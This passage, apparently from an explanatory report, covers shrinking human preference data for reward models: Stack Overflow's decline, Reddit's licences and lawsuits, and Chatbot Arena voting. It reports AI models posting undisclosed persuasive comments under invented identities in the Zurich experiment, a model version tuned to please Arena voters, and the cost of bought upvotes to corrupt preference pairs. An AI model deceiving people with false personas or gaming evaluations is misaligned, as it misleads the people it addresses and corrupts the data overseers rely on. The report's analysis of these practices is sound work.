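Differences between programming languages also suggest that ChatGPT caused the decline. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell more than average, and languages with more projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, generally lost more posts (the correlation was −0.45). ChatGPT was trained on more examples of those languages and was presumably better at them. A general loss of interest in Stack Overflow would not obviously produce this pattern.

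Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) reached a similar result in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* using a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining data that the event did not affect. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, they found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. They found no such fall on Reddit, which makes it unlikely that people were just tired of online forums. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, take this contrast to mean that AI replaces the exchange of knowledge rather than social contact.

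### Moderation and other causes

Monthly questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the only cause of the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its start to around 2014. According to the blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, the site began removing duplicates and questions deemed poor faster that year. A newcomer's question could be closed within minutes as a duplicate of an eight-year-old thread about something slightly different. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. In April 2018, one of the company's vice-presidents wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist.

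The timing only loosely fits strict moderation as an explanation for the decline. March 2014 was the busiest month, but PPC Land's annual question totals stayed above two million until 2017 and peaked in 2016, at 2.18 million. The blog post dates the sustained decline to March 2018, when questions were down 14.2% from a year earlier. Strict moderation may have taken years to affect the totals, since experienced users knew the rules and kept asking questions.

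Moderation also can't explain the speed of the later fall. Monthly questions fell by an average of about 7% a year between March 2014 and November 2022, and have fallen by about 71% a year since. September 2026 had 969 questions; at the earlier pace, it would have had about 82,000. The decline had already sped up by 2022. Annual questions fell from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 15% a year, although the pandemic had inflated the 2020 figure. Even at that pace, September 2026 would have had about 58,000 questions.

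The fall has sped up each year as AI models improved. The number of new questions dropped by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. Techzine blames AI assistants built into code editors, which developers can use without opening another window.

A third explanation is that the company lost the trust of its volunteers. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) studies the moderators' strike of 2023, which began after the company told moderators to stop acting against suspected AI-written posts. Drawing on 2,070 messages and 14 interviews, as summarised in the blog post, it concludes that relations had been getting worse for years as the company went from discussing its decisions with users to announcing them. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) examines how contributors reacted to another source of friction, the company's own AI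 products.

The strike began in June 2023, just after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues analysed. It can't explain the 25% drop they found, though it may have added to later losses. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* argues that AI sped up a decline that had other causes, and cites the company's layoff of 28% of its staff in October 2023. But the layoffs came almost a year after ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence of an earlier cause. The paper's other example, the closing of the general question site Yahoo Answers in 2021, is more convincing because no chatbot was then a serious rival.

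These causes probably worked together. A programmer who had been told off for asking a duplicate question had more reason to switch to a chatbot, which answers repeated questions without complaint. Strict moderation may help explain why people left so quickly once chatbots were available. Looser rules have not brought them back so far. The monthly count kept falling after Stack Overflow began to accept questions about opinions and experience in February 2026.

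### The company's reply

The count of fewer than 1,000 Stack Overflow questions a month reached Hacker News, a technology discussion site, on 28 October 2026 and drew around 700 comments. The next day Stack Overflow published "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reprints much of the text, in which the company's senior vice-president of community argues that people now reach the same knowledge in other ways. For instance, an AI tool may give a developer an answer that somebody first wrote on Stack Overflow. The company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had earlier told ITPro that "Stack is far from dead" (*If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, 2026).

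The reply also cites the company's annual survey, in which 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the 2023 survey recruited people through Stack Overflow and related sites, so it mostly reached those who still used them. If the company recruited the same way in 2026, the true share who visit less often is probably higher.

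In the reprinted text, the company's argument is about its archive, which PPC Land puts at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. The company does not dispute the count of new questions. The archive is still useful for training reward models, but it can't be used to learn which answers people prefer about software released after most users had left.

### Harder questions, but fewer of them

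Han and colleagues found good evidence that the remaining questions are more advanced. They randomly sampled 30 Python questions a day over five years, 54,600 in all, and had an open AI model sort them into basic, intermediate and advanced. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The intermediate share, previously just over half, also fell.

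The boundaries between these levels are unclear. Four trained people had sorted 324 questions by hand, and all four agreed on only 124 of them. The team checked the AI model against those 124, which were presumably the easiest to classify. As a second test, the researchers measured the complexity of the code in the questions by counting the points where a program can take different paths. Across 13 languages, complexity ended up about 5% above its earlier trend. The difficulty labels changed in the same direction, but by much more.

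These percentages are shares of a shrinking total, and the number of advanced questions has fallen too. The next table applies the team's Python shares to the Data Explorer's counts for the whole site. The result is rough because the mix may differ in other languages.

| Level | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | about 36,500 | about 280 | −99% |
| Advanced | about 16,400 | about 2,200 | −86% |

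If advanced questions still made up 54% of the total in September 2026, there were about 520 of them that month. Stack Overflow has lost most of its hard questions as well as nearly all its easy ones, so it has not become a busy forum for experts.

Han and colleagues estimate that, overall, questions about 30 programming languages ended up about 80% below trend. The trend was already falling, so the drop from the 2022 level was larger than 80%.

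The losses also varied by subject. Easy questions disappeared mainly from topics that already had many posts, such as loops and web scraping, where an AI model had plenty of examples to learn from. On rare topics, the team found no significant change in the share of easy questions. New subjects still appear. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface went from 0.008% to 0.15% of the total, and advanced questions with that tag were more likely than basic ones to involve other new tools. New votes are therefore more concentrated on difficult and unusual problems than old ones were, with very little on what beginners ask.

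Votes show none of this shift towards harder questions, at least in the first six months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at each post's score five weeks after it appeared. If ChatGPT had mainly replaced bad questions, the share of questions with negative scores should have fallen, but it stayed flat. The share with positive scores rose slightly for a short time. Among answers, the shares with positive, zero and negative scores followed their earlier trends. The team concluded that ChatGPT was replacing good posts as well as bad ones.

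The two findings are compatible because votes don't measure difficulty. A basic question can be clear and useful to thousands of people, while a hard one may interest almost nobody. The loss of easy questions also grew much larger after the vote study ended. A reward model trained on votes could lose most of its examples for beginners without its developers noticing, because the average score might not change.

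### Who stopped taking part

Researchers disagree about whether newcomers or experienced users left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how often the author had posted before, and compared each group with the same group on three of the other sites (Segmentfault did not provide this information). The estimated falls below are converted from the model's coefficients.

| Author's earlier posts | Fall in posts |
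|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1–10 | 22% |
| 11–100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

Users with more than ten earlier posts cut back on answers more than on questions. The researchers suggest that answering became less rewarding because fewer people were there to see the answers.

Burtch, Lee and Chen instead found a sharp drop among new users. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) also cites earlier work finding that newer users with few ties to the site left while experienced users stayed. The choice of comparison sites may explain part of the disagreement. If first-time posts were also falling on the mathematics and Russian-language sites, difference-in-differences would subtract that fall and leave only a small effect.

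More recent research finds that experts are leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an increasing rate, The News International reports. Huxiu suggests this may be because AI-written text makes it harder for experts to get credit for their effort. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, covers the same research under a headline claiming that quality "decays exponentially" once AI arrives. The steady scores of early 2023 don't contradict this, because they may predate most of the departures. Scores would also be a poor way to detect such a loss, since a site with fewer experts has fewer voters who can recognise a bad answer.

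Active users were always a minority. In Stack Overflow's survey (2025), 31% of respondents said they had never asked, answered, voted or commented on the site, and another 37.5% said they did so less than once a year. Only 1.6% took part at least daily. With so few regular contributors, losing a few thousand of them can change what the site publishes and whose preferences its votes record.

### AI-written answers in the archive

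AI models may have written some of the answers that people still post. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, because they read well but were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Many other sites in the Stack Exchange network announced similar rules. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) looked for signs of AI writing in 3.8 million answers posted on 170 sites in the network between January 2019 and March 2024. It excluded Stack Overflow, which is so large that it would have dominated the results.

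Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers with these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. To check whether ordinary drift in vocabulary could explain the rise, Liu made 1,000 lists of other words that had been equally common. The list that rose most was only about 7% above trend.

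The rise varied widely between sites. Liu ranked the sites by how many of their pre-ChatGPT answers had been edited within 30 days of posting. The AI-typical words rose by about 29% relative to comparable words on the third of sites with the least editing, and did not rise on the third with the most. The sites with the largest increases include small forums about technical products, such as the one for the online shop software Magento, while a site for sceptics and another for role-playing games showed no change.

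The pattern also appears in answers that nobody edited, so it is not simply the result of editors removing the telltale words. It follows how often people revised their own answers, not how often others corrected them. People who keep their answers up to date may have less use for a chatbot, or small technical forums may have been more tolerant of AI text. Liu had no data on who used AI and could not tell which explanation was right.

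These figures don't measure how many answers were AI-written. Only 5.6% of answers contained any of the words in 2021 and 2022, so a 14% rise means that fewer than one more answer in a hundred contained them. Some AI-written answers contain none of the words, and some people picked the words up from reading AI text. The data end in March 2024, and newer models may use different words.

An upvote on an AI-written answer is still a human judgement, but the resulting preference pair no longer compares two pieces of human writing. This might help a little, because reward models trained only on votes for human answers did badly on AI-written text in Rosset and colleagues' tests, and a few AI-written answers would make the training data more like what the model must later score. But nobody labelled these answers, so a developer who wants purely human data can't reliably filter out the AI-written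 ones. Discarding everything posted after November 2022 would also remove all the answers about newer software.

### From fewer answers to fewer pairs

A preference pair needs two answers to the same question, so the supply of pairs can shrink faster than the supply of answers. A question with n answers gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a question that would once have drawn four answers now draws two, it gives one pair instead of six, and if it draws only one answer, it gives none.

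The average number of answers per question is not enough to calculate how much preference data has been lost, because the number of answer pairs depends mostly on how many questions still get many answers. Two questions with two answers each give two pairs in total, while one question with four answers and one with none give six.

*ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) counts questions and answers on Stack Overflow for the five months before and the five months after ChatGPT's release. Its totals are higher than the Data Explorer's current ones, probably because users have since deleted many of the posts.

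| | July–November 2022 | December 2022–April 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 674,425 | 578,115 | −14% |
| Answers | 543,533 | 425,391 | −22% |
| Questions with an accepted answer | 212,775 | 157,187 | −26% |
| Questions with no answer | 249,617 | 248,703 | −0.4% |
| Answers per question | 0.81 | 0.74 | −9% |

The number of unanswered questions hardly changed while the total number of questions fell, so the unanswered share rose from 37% to 43%. Accepted answers fell even more than answers overall. Acceptance is the site's only signal from a person whose problem is known, because only the asker can accept an answer.

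These totals give a lower limit for the number of pairs. A question with n answers has at least n − 1 pairs. In the first period, 424,808 answered questions had 543,533 answers in total, so there were at least 543,533 − 424,808 = 118,725 pairs. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 95,979 for the second period, which is 19% lower.

The extra answers also show that most questions produced no pairs. At most 118,725 of the 674,425 questions in the first period, or 18%, can have had two or more answers, although some will have gained more later. The average number of answers per answered question barely changed, from 1.28 to 1.29, so pairs disappeared in those first months mainly because fewer questions were answered.

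It is unclear whether that is still true, since Da Silva and colleagues' data end in April 2023. If the 969 questions from September 2026 drew answers at the same rate as in early 2023, they would give at least about 160 pairs. At that monthly rate, Stack Overflow would take nearly five years to match the 9,270 pairs in HelpSteer, a small paid dataset.

The usual filters would remove many of these pairs. Few new questions are likely to reach SHP-2's minimum score of 5 with so few people voting, and answers without votes would be excluded too. The timestamp rule would remove more pairs, because the first answer may get the only vote on a site with little activity.

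Firm figures are harder to find for votes than for questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that votes per post held steady, so a quarter fewer posts would mean a quarter fewer votes. The simov-labs report gives an average score of 5.2 per question, down from 65 in 2008, but the oldest questions have had the most time to collect votes and are often about the most common problems.

Fewer votes would also make each pair less reliable. If one answer has a score of 1 and the other has 0, a single reader decided the label. That reader may have upvoted the answer because it was first on the page or the only one there at the time, and no later votes outweighed that one.

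The old pairs will also become outdated. When software changes, a correct answer can become wrong, and the site corrects this only if someone posts a better answer and enough readers vote for it. The Populist badges show that this still happens, but not often. If no one returns to vote, the outdated answer keeps its lead, and a reward model trained on the archive will learn to prefer it.

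## Reddit: data licences, lawsuits and automated accounts

Burtch, Lee and Chen found no drop in activity on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that the site had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 116 million a year earlier. It holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to Fischer.

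Most of those daily users could not vote because they were logged out. Oberoi (2026) puts the share at nearly 59% in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*, which leaves about 53 million who could have voted on a given day. Reddit has warned shareholders that daily users could fall by a tenth or more in the fourth quarter because search engines are sending it fewer visitors. The lost visitors would probably be mostly logged out, so the number of votes may hardly change. Reddit users still cast votes in large numbers, but the company has restricted who can collect them.

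### From free scraping to paid access

When the Stanford team built SHP, anyone could download Reddit comments with their scores and posting times through the site's API, an interface that lets programs request data. An archive called Pushshift also regularly published copies of the whole site. The team had no agreement with Reddit and never contacted the company. Under the terms of the time, users owned what they wrote, and developers could copy and display it under a licence that Reddit could revoke and that developers could not pass on to others. The team therefore took no responsibility for what others did with the dataset.

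In July 2023 Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 API requests above a free limit. Its new terms barred developers from training AI models on posts without the rights holders' permission. Reddit also cut off the Reddit archive Pushshift from its data, and later restored the service only for moderators. Thousands of subreddits closed temporarily in protest, mostly because the price would force popular apps for reading Reddit to shut down.

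The obstacle for researchers was the ban on training, not the price, which was low enough for a project like SHP. Collecting up to 7,500 posts from each of 18 subreddits takes roughly 135,000 requests, plus 18,000 searches to find the posts. That would cost about $37 at the 2023 price, or take just over a day at the free limit of 100 requests a minute.

In 2026 Reddit began to close the API altogether. The dates below come from Constantin's *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (2026) and from Fischer.

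| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops taking new requests for API access |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds, which list new posts for other programs, end |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Tests of a fully logged-in site begin outside the United States |
| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts cutting off apps that have not registered |
| March 2027 | The remaining public API access ends |

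More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move to Reddit's Developer Platform, where they run on Reddit's servers. The move may keep moderators' tools working, but it does not replace a public source of bulk data. People who follow a link or search result will still see the linked page, so an outsider could check a single comment but not sample a whole subreddit. Companies with existing agreements keep their access, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

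### What the licences cover

Reddit announced a licence to Google in February 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year, and one to OpenAI that May. In its 2024 prospectus, Reddit valued the licences it had signed that January at $203 million over two to three years, so the earliest must have ended or be about to end. Reddit has not announced replacements. Its shares fell 21% in a day in July 2026 when its results included no new deal (The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026). The company said it was still talking to partners and also wanted chatbots to credit Reddit and send people to its site. Constantin mentions that Reddit was considering cutting Google off that month. In October, Reddit said it would continue to license its content.

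The contracts are not public, but in practice they very likely cover votes. Both announcements said the buyer would get Reddit's Data API, which returns each comment's net score and posting time along with its text. Google and OpenAI could therefore build preference pairs as Stanford did, using newer comments. Neither company has said whether it does so, or whether its contract would allow it.

Reddit also holds records it has never made public, including who cast each vote and when. A licensee could use them to correct for position and herding, as Liu, Wang and Lee did for Stack Exchange. There is no public evidence that Reddit sells these records.

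### The lawsuits

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for copying its posts to train the chatbot Claude without permission. The complaint cites Askell and colleagues' 2021 work on forum votes, so the dispute includes a dataset built from votes.

Reddit sued Anthropic on five claims under California law, including breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass on its servers, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright case. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to San Francisco Superior Court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, but her order decided only where the case would be heard, and it relied on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

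An AI company accused of infringing copyright can argue that training is fair use, but fair use is no defence to breach of contract. Copyright also protects the wording of a comment but probably not its score. If Reddit wins its contract claims, it will have a way to control the use of scores as preference data, even if copyright does not give it one.

In a second case, filed in October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data collectors over indirect copying. The defendants include SerpApi, which sells access to Google's search results. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that the claims are about Reddit posts taken from those results. Reddit relies on a US law against getting round technical protections on copyrighted works. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that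 a federal judge in Manhattan mostly refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. The case was still going on in November, when another judge had just dismissed a similar suit by Google against SerpApi, though Google may refile it. Neither of Reddit's cases has produced a ruling on whether the copying was legal.

### Stack Exchange's open licence

Stack Exchange users publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA). Anyone may copy and adapt the posts, even commercially, if they credit the authors and release any adaptation under the same licence. Nobody can withdraw that permission from people who follow the licence's terms. The company also regularly publishes copies of its database, called data dumps. These include scores, posting times and a dated list of votes, most of which don't identify the voter.

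Stack Exchange has made its data dumps harder to get. In June 2023 it stopped publishing them, then resumed after users protested. In July 2024 it moved them from the Internet Archive to its own site, where users must log in and confirm that they do not intend to use the file to train a large language model. Anyone who passes a dump on for that purpose may lose access to future ones. Many users objected that the Creative Commons licence forbids adding such restrictions. The penalty is mild, and volunteers have kept uploading copies elsewhere.

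Stack Overflow also sells convenient access to the same material. Under an agreement announced in May 2024, OpenAI uses a paid interface called OverflowAPI and credits Stack Overflow in ChatGPT. The companies did not disclose the price. Some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. Moderators suspended accounts and restored the text, which the site can keep under the same licence that lets outsiders reuse it.

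Outsiders can still check a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes against the original data. Reddit collects far more votes than Stack Exchange, but it is becoming impossible for outsiders to check models trained on new Reddit votes in the same way.

### Payment or enclosure

The argument for licensing is that AI companies profit from other people's work and from a site that somebody else pays to run. They may also draw away its visitors by answering questions themselves. A licence can also set conditions. One of Reddit's complaints against Anthropic is that scraping ignores users' privacy choices. Downloaded datasets do have this problem, because if someone deletes a comment from Reddit, it remains in every existing copy of a dataset that includes it, such as SHP.

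But the people who wrote the comments get none of the money, and both Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) and Heer's *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (2026) object to this. Each user would get little if Reddit shared the money equally. Its non-advertising revenue, which includes licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about 90 cents for each of its 53 million logged-in daily users. The most active contributors could get more if Reddit paid per comment or upvote, but this would also give people a reason to post more and buy votes.

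Critics argue that licensing closes off something that used to be open to everyone. Mike Masnick makes this case in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), and later added that access fees meant for AI companies also shut out everyone else. Masnick also points out that users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in their posts. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worries in Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026) that people who read without an account will lose access to the site's communities.

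"Enclosure" describes what has happened to preference data more accurately than "payment" does, though it exaggerates how open Reddit was. The site's old terms never gave the public a general right to reuse posts. The largest AI companies can afford a licence, while university researchers and small developers lose the means to build a successor to SHP or to check what others have built. Reddit does not depend on licence fees to survive, since advertising brings in about 95% of its revenue. It could sell recent data to companies and release older votes to researchers, with deleted comments removed, and lose little advertising or licensing revenue.

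### How much of Reddit is written by AI

Access to new votes is worth less if software wrote the comments or cast the votes. The best measurement of AI-written text across Reddit found little of it, but the data are old. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran a detector on posts from three sites between January 2022 and October 2024. The share flagged as AI-written rose from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit and from about 2% to 39% on the question site Quora. ChatGPT did not exist in January 2022, so most of the initial 1.3% was probably human writing that the detector misjudged. Models have improved since October 2024, and their text may be harder to detect.

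Reddit's own figures are more recent, but they measure spam, which can come from people and doesn't include many AI-written comments. In July 2026 Reddit reported more than 23 million views of spam a day and said its updated AI systems were preventing about 25,000 spam posts and comments daily (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). The second figure also leaves out spam the systems missed.

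### The Zurich experiment

A University of Zurich study showed how easily AI comments could go unnoticed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They told users and moderators only after the experiment ended. The subreddit supplied 41,646 of SHP's pairs, nearly 11% of the total, but SHP contains none of these comments because its data ends before 2023.

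The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. The generic reply used only the post. The personalised reply also used guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model made from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the subreddit.

Users there award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, and the researchers counted these. According to their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, personalised replies earned a delta about 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the model trained on the subreddit's past successes 9%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time.

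These numbers probably overstate the AI's advantage over people. The team randomised posts among the three kinds of AI reply, but not between AI and human replies. The human average includes quick remarks from people who weren't trying hard to persuade anyone, so a fairer test would have paired each AI reply with a careful human one. A delta also records what somebody was willing to say in public that day, and the change of mind may not last. The difference between personalised and generic replies is too small to show that the profiling helped.

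The ethical objections were stronger than the statistical ones. Nobody had consented to take part, and the subreddit's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts used invented identities that gave their arguments weight, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one prompt, the team told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using downloaded threads from the same subreddit, without experimenting on its members.

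The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that the risk of AI manipulation was important enough to study in a real setting, and that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan but advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the moderators made the study public in April 2025, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team agreed not to publish.

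According to the draft, users never said they suspected that AI had written the comments, although Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts. The comments received thousands of upvotes. A dataset built from those threads would treat the comments as human answers and often label them as preferred. The votes would still be real judgements, but partly judgements of false life stories.

### Bought votes and checks for humans

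Marketers have a growing reason to fake comments and votes. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that chatbots cite Reddit more than almost any other source. A planted recommendation can therefore reach people who never visit the site. Novaknown, a small news site, found a seller offering upvotes at two cents each and estimated that about 40 cents' worth would lift a post into the range that chatbots quote.

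At that price, corrupting a preference pair is cheap. Suppose an earlier comment has a score of 10 and a later advertisement has a score of 6. Fourteen bought upvotes, costing 28 cents, raise the advertisement's score to 20. The pair now passes the timestamp rule and the filter that requires a score ratio of at least 2. If the bought votes arrive early, herding may bring real ones too, and the buyer will need fewer. However, there seems to be no public estimate of how many bought votes get past Reddit's defences.

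In May 2025, soon after the Zurich study came out, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that users were human. So far, Reddit asks for proof only when it suspects that an account is automated, according to Novaknown. Users will not need to give a real name to log in, which protects people who discuss their health or their employer but also makes it easier to run several accounts.

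Reddit has also replaced parts of Automod, a tool that applies rules written by moderators, with AI enforcement, and new communities can no longer use Automod to remove or filter posts. AI will therefore help decide which comments people can vote on. Verifying that a human runs an account cannot correct for that, and it does not stop a real person from pasting in a chatbot's answer or selling an upvote for two cents.

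## Chatbot Arena: public votes on model answers

Chatbot Arena is a website that collects public votes on answers written by AI models. Visitors can use many models for free, and in return they say which of two answers is better. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the site in May 2023. They later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, and it became a company in April 2025. Each vote is a direct choice between two answers to the same prompt, so it fits the Bradley-Terry model much better than a forum score does.

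### From a vote to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of the answers, declaring a tie or rejecting both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Visitors can also choose which models to compare, but those votes don't affect the ranking because the names are visible.

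Ranking models by their average win rate would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. A reward model scores each answer separately, whereas Arena gives each AI model a single score for all its answers. If models A and B have Arena Scores a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means 76%.

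Suppose models A, B and C play 100 matches per pair, with no ties. A beats B 64 times and B beats C 64 times, which suggests that A scores 100 points above B and B scores 100 points above C. A should then beat C 76 times, but it wins only 70. No set of scores matches all three results, and the best fit has gaps of about 83 points instead of 100.

| Pair | Actual wins for the first model | Wins predicted by the fitted scores |
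|---|---|---|
| A and B | 64 | 62 |
| B and C | 64 | 62 |
| A and C | 70 | 72 |

If voters had never compared A's answers directly with C's, the formula would have rated A 200 points above C based on their results against B. Arena needs such indirect comparisons because 400 models make 79,800 possible pairs. The comparisons work only if a model that beats B on one month's prompts would also beat it on another month's prompts.

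### Biases that the design removes and keeps

Visitors can't see earlier votes, so those votes can't influence theirs. Each visitor sees both answers at the same time, so neither has longer to collect votes and the data needs no timestamp rule. Hiding the models' names removes the kind of advantage that well-known authors have on Stack Exchange. The voter also wrote the prompt, so they know what kind of help they wanted, as an asker does when accepting an answer.

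Voters choose to take part, and they may differ from most people who use AI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as leaning towards software developers, and cites a count of topics in 33,000 conversations from the site that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of languages has broadened since the launch, with prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The votes also come from many people. One set of 16,038 votes came from 6,120 voters, while about 20 workers had produced most of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data when Anthropic's team first reviewed the workers.

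Experts disagree about how good the votes are. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the site's founding paper, reports that the votes agree well with those of expert raters. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which would make the voters no better than a coin toss. In one case, voters preferred an answer with a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells annotation and competes with Arena for customers, so it has an interest in finding fault. Its figure also depends on how it chose the 500 votes.

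Length and style clearly affect the votes. The site's own researchers, Frick, Li and colleagues, measured this in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a set of tests for reward models. Always picking the longer answer matched voters' choices on hard prompts 59.8% of the time, while GPT-4o, the best single AI judge they tried, matched them only 67.7% of the time. On questions with checkable answers, picking the longer one was right just 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

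Developers can exploit such tastes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to please voters, without making this clear enough, according to a statement from the site quoted by Willison (2025). Surge AI gives an example in which this model, when asked for the time, replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not answer. The site released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, which it calls battles, and added the version that Meta had published.

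People could also vote dishonestly to raise or lower a model's score. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites several studies of this risk. Hiding the models' names makes such voting harder, and the site screens for bots, looks for suspicious voters and limits daily votes from each internet address.

### How the style adjustment works

Arena tries to separate style from substance by adding features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only feature, and scores on the scale that reward models use, the formula becomes

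P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = a − b + γs

Here s is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their total length, and γ measures how much voters favour length. The real adjustment also counts headings, lists and bold text. The difference in length between the same two models' answers varies from one comparison to the next, so the fit can estimate γ and the scores together.

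For example, suppose A wins 64% of its battles with B and always writes answers three times as long. Then s is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, and x must be about 0.58 to give a 64% win rate. If the estimate of γ from votes on other models is 0.5, length contributes 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, to x, and the remaining gap between the scores is about 0.33. At equal lengths, A would win about 58% of the time.

The length adjustment treats useful explanation and padding alike, so a model loses credit for both. It also corrects the ranking but leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on the published votes learns the voters' preference for length unless the developer makes a similar correction.

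### Which tests predict what voters prefer

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a test such as RewardBench. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that this can mislead, since one of their reward models scored much higher on RewardBench without producing a better main model. Frick and colleagues ran a larger experiment to find out which tests are reliable.

Researchers had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each chose a preferred answer for every prompt, and the researchers used each reward model's choices to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. The copies differed only in which reward model had made the choices. The researchers then put all nine copies on Chatbot Arena with three unaltered Llama models and collected 12,190 votes. Each vote compared two models' answers, so each model took part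 in about 2,000 battles.

Five of the nine copies scored higher than the original model, and the other four scored lower by amounts within the margin of error. The best copy gained 38 points, closing most of the gap with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 1228.

Before this, the team had tested the reward models on 16,038 earlier Arena votes, mainly for accuracy and rank agreement. Accuracy is how often a reward model picks the answer the voter preferred. Rank agreement is how closely its ranking of 20 AI models by average score matches the voters' ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The table gives both measures for hard prompts, along with the Arena Score of the Llama copy trained on each reward model's choices.

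| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank agreement | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| None (original Llama 8B) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Accuracy best predicted the final scores, while rank agreement barely predicted them. Skywork Gemma 27B put the 20 models in nearly the right order but often picked the wrong answer within a pair. Its mistakes averaged out over thousands of answers when it ranked models, but not in training, where each wrong choice became a training example.

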